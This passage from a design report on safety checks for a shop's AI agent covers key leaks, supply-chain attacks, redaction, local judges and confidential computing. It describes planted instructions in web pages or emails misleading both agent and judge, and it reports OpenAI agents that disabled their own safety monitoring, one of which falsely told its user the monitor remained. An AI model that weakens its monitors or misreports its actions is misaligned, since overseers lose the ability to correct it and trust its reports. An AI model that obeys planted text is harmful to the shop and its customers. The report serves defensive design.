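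A thief who steals the model key can run up the shop's bill. A stolen key to the refund tool would be worse, because the thief could pay refunds directly, bypassing the agent and any check on it. A checker doesn't need the refund key, since it only has to return a verdict.

A check can expose keys even when nobody breaks in. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many developers run on their own servers, lets them add checks called guardrails. In March, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that if a custom guardrail returned the whole request along with its result, the gateway could write the request's keys into its logs in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring data could read the keys. LiteLLM has fixed the fault, which a guardrail that returned only a verdict and a reason code would not have triggered.

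A gateway or checker that runs locally can still be compromised through its updates. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a version containing software that steals credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a key in a file that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. The bad version stayed on the main public index of Python packages for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Thieves were trying stolen cloud credentials within hours. The number of victims is unknown because one company's automated systems can download a package many times, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

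The signature offered no protection because LiteLLM's genuine release system had produced it. In an earlier attack, in March, two bad versions of LiteLLM were on the same index for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names a security scanner in the company's own release process as the likely way in. Customers who used the official packaged server were not affected because it specified exact versions of its components and so didn't install the bad ones. A company that waited a day before installing any update would have avoided both attacks, but the same delay would leave it exposed for longer when an update fixes a serious flaw.

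### Text that influences the judge

A judge that receives the agent's full context also reads text written by outsiders, such as web pages, emails and delivery notes. If an instruction planted in that text leads the agent to propose a bad action, it may also lead the judge to allow that action.

A judge model adds less protection if the planted text that misleads the agent can also mislead the judge. Suppose planted text misleads the agent in 5% of attempts, and the judge independently misses 10% of the resulting calls. Then 0.5% of attempts succeed. If any text that misleads the agent also misleads the judge, 5% succeed, the same as with no judge. The real figure is probably in between, and it depends on how similar the two models are and how much of the same text they read. A weakness in an outside judge may also affect every company that uses it.

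Designers can reduce this influence by withholding untrusted text from the judge, as Claude Code's auto mode does with tool results. They can also restrict what the judge can change. If the shop's judge can block refunds but can't approve any above the $75 limit, a misled judge could still allow an unrequested $40 refund but not a $500 one.

Customers can also be attackers. In ActGov's threat model, Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's original instruction is trustworthy and that attacks arrive in material the agent reads later. That assumption fits an employee using an assistant better than a shop serving strangers. Microsoft describes a public support chatbot that requires no sign-in, where an attacker questions the agent to find out which tools and customer data it can reach. An intent check offers little protection here, because the attacker did ask for the data. The shop needs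 a rule that lets signed-in customers reach only their own records.

### Checks within the agent's reach

These risks favour keeping checks in-house, but an agent may be able to interfere with a check that runs locally. OpenAI described two cases from October 2026 in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

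These two cases show that an agent can weaken a check without anyone attacking it, though they are too few to show how often this happens. The danger depends mostly on the agent's permissions. The shop's agent has tools to look up customers, pay refunds, send email and ask for approvals, but none that can edit the software that checks it. A coding agent with a shell on the same machine as its checker may be able to edit the checker's files.

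Moving the decision point to another company protects the rules and the judge, but not the enforcement point. If the agent can edit its host's settings, it may be able to stop the host from consulting the outside service. By running both the decision point and the enforcement point on a separate server, under an account the agent can't use, the shop can keep them out of the agent's reach without sending anything to another company. ActGov's security depends on a similar separation, since Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify the enforcement layer and that every action passes through it.

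The shop can also look for bypassed checks by comparing two counts. If its payment provider recorded 40 refunds today and the decision point allowed only 38, at least two refunds were made without passing the check. An outside company could make this comparison without receiving any customer data or conversations.

### Redaction and codes

Redaction removes personal details before the text leaves the shop. The simplest method replaces each detail with a blank. Another, often called tokenisation, replaces it with a code and keeps the key to the codes inside the shop. Here is the kettle complaint before and after, with invented details:

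```
Before:  This is Ana Ruiz, 14 Mill Lane. My $89 kettle, order
         K-3118, arrived cracked, and hot water from it burned
         my hand. Please refund me.
```

After:   This is PERSON_1, ADDRESS_1. My $89 kettle, order
         ORDER_1, arrived cracked, and [HEALTH DETAIL].
         Please refund me.
```

A checker that receives the second version can still answer some of the shop's questions. The table compares codes with plain blanks.

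| Question | Can the checker answer with blanks? | Can it answer with codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund above $75? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the customer ask for a refund? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the order belong to this customer? | No | Yes, if the order record uses the same codes |
| Has this person agreed to marketing? | No | Yes, if the consent record uses the same codes |
| Is this email going to the courier or to another customer? | No | Only if the code includes the role, such as COURIER_1 |
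| Is the injury serious enough for a manager to handle the complaint? | No | No |

Replacing names with consistent codes preserves the links between records, which often determine whether an action is allowed. In Yang and colleagues' test of coding agents, judges missed far more forbidden job cancellations when they lacked the tool results that showed who owned each job. Blanking out the owners' names would remove the same information. The researchers removed whole tool results rather than just names, so the test doesn't measure how much redaction would reduce accuracy.

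Removing text can also improve a judge's verdicts, as it helped Anthropic's classifier catch overreach. The shop should run its judge on the full and shortened versions of the same labelled conversations and compare the miss rates and false block rates.

The other drawback is that any personal details the detector misses go to the checker. Suppose it finds 95% of them and its errors are independent. A message with one detail would have it removed 95% of the time, but a customer record with 20 details, such as names and addresses from two years of orders, would have them all removed only about 36% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so the same surname could leak in every request about one customer.

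Detectors also remove text they should keep. If one mistook the kettle brand Russell Hobbs for a person's name and removed it, the judge would be unable to tell which product the customer bought. As the Notion breach showed, removing the labels from a transcript doesn't remove a password in its text, so the shop's detector should look for keys and passwords as well as names.

The shop can change what its own tools return, though it can't edit the requests that Copilot Studio sends to a checker. If the lookup tool returned only the kettle order instead of two years of purchases, neither the agent nor the checker would receive the friend's address. This takes little effort and needs no detector, but the agent would have to make another call when a customer asks about an older order.

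### Sending facts instead of text

The shop could withhold the conversation altogether and send a short record of facts:

```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "amount": 89,
  "order_belongs_to_customer": true,
  "customer_asked_for": "refund",
  "manager_approved": false
}
```

This hides the customer's name, the address and the burned hand from the outside judge. It also makes planted text less able to influence the judge, because each field accepts only a few kinds of value. For example, a field that must be true or false can't hold a sentence from a delivery note.

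The planted text can still mislead whatever fills in the fields. Ordinary code can supply four of these facts from the call and the shop's records. The fifth, what the customer asked for, needs a model to read the message, as in ActGov. The shop has to run that model itself or send the message to a company that does. If the shop already uses an outside model for its agent, the same provider could do this extraction, so no additional company would receive the message. The extraction should be a separate request that leaves out the agent's explanations, or the agent's mistakes may end up in the record.

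Accuracy suffers most when a case depends on something nobody thought to list. For example, the record has no field for a wedding present arriving after the wedding, so a checker judging what is reasonable would treat it like any other late parcel. The checker also can't correct a wrong fact in the record, because it never receives the message.

This method may also make the outside service unnecessary. Once the shop has reduced a decision to five fields, a fixed rule on its own server can make it in microseconds. An outside service is still useful if it has information the shop lacks, such as which accounts have defrauded other retailers.

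### Running a judge on the shop's own machines

An open-weight judge can read the whole conversation without sending it to another company. It needs a computer with enough memory for the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, the 9-billion-parameter version of Kev, the judge in the Decision Gate, needs 18 gigabytes, and the 27-billion-parameter version needs 54. Each fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, with some room left for the conversation. DeepSeek-V3, the judge in Yang's tests of AgentTrust, has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need at least nine such processors.

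A small company would leave this hardware idle for most of the day. If its agent proposes 1,000 tool calls a day and each check takes 1.3 seconds, the judge runs for only about 22 minutes. An outside service can share its machines among many customers, so it can charge less for each check. A company with several agents, or one that already runs its own models, has less idle time to pay for.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on what the judge is asked. The agent became less reliable when Yu and colleagues' version of PolicyGuard, which has to interpret a whole airline policy, used a local model as the judge. But two checks based on open models made no errors in Jing and colleagues' test, where every case stated the permissions in writing. A local judge may therefore do better with a narrow question and clear evidence. The shop could ask a local model whether the customer requested a refund,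 and use fixed rules for the amount and the approval.

Keeping the judge in-house also makes the shop responsible for its security. The LiteLLM attacks hit software on customers' own machines, and a judge server that holds every conversation is an attractive target for data theft. The server should have no access to the refund tool, and it should delete each conversation after returning a verdict unless the shop has a reason to keep it.

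### A managed engine in a private network

A company can have a vendor run the checker inside the company's own section of the vendor's cloud. Google Cloud customers, for example, can set up its semantic governance engine in their own virtual private cloud, a network that other customers can't enter, and reach it through private addresses. The engine usually takes two or three minutes to start, plus the time to configure the network.

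This arrangement shields the traffic from the public internet and from other customers, but the vendor's software still has to read the conversation. A private address also doesn't show where the language model runs or what data the vendor keeps, so the contract has to cover both.

If the shop's agent and order records are already on Google's cloud, using Google's engine may not send data to any new company. Otherwise, Google becomes a new recipient, much like any other outside checker.

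The judge can receive the same text as it would in an ordinary outside service, so this option need not reduce accuracy. The company pays for the model's usage, which Google logs for each check, and for staff who understand the network. A large company can also use one central engine to check agents in many separate projects. That makes rules easier to manage, but it puts conversations from different departments in one place, where a single careless administrator could expose them all.

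### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to let an outside service process data that its own staff can't read. It relies on processors that encrypt a program's memory while the program runs, so that administrators of the machine, or intruders with the same powers, find only scrambled data. For the shop's judge it would work as follows:

1. The checking company loads its judge software into the protected memory.
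2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded code, a short number that changes if the code changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The shop's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the shop has approved.
4. If they match, the shop sends the conversation, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.
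5. The program decrypts the conversation, runs the judge and returns a verdict.

This would give the shop more assurance than Notion had. Fireworks promised to keep no data but kept some, and Notion couldn't see that. With attestation, the shop could confirm that the checker was running a particular version of its software, and a reviewer could read that version to find out whether it stores conversations. The review is essential because the hardware only identifies the code, so a program that logs every conversation can pass attestation as easily as one that doesn't.

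Each update to the checker has a new fingerprint, so the shop or an auditor it trusts has to approve it. If the shop accepted anything with the vendor's signature, it would also accept a malicious release like LiteLLM's in October. Accepting only reviewed versions would stop the checker from receiving conversations after each update until the review was finished, and the shop's refunds could stop too if its system fails closed.

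Attestation doesn't change the verdicts, because the judge runs the same model on the same text. The judge is therefore as accurate as before, and planted text can influence it just as easily. Attestation requires suitable processors, takes some extra time to encrypt data as it moves between them, and makes faults harder to find because the vendor's engineers can't look inside the running program. The shop should measure the delay on a busy day, using conversations of realistic length. It also has to trust the chip's maker, because a flaw in the hardware or a stolen signing key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

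The protection does not cover the program's output. If the judge's written explanation mentioned the burned hand, the checking company would have that sentence in its logs, so the shop should still ask for numeric reason codes instead.
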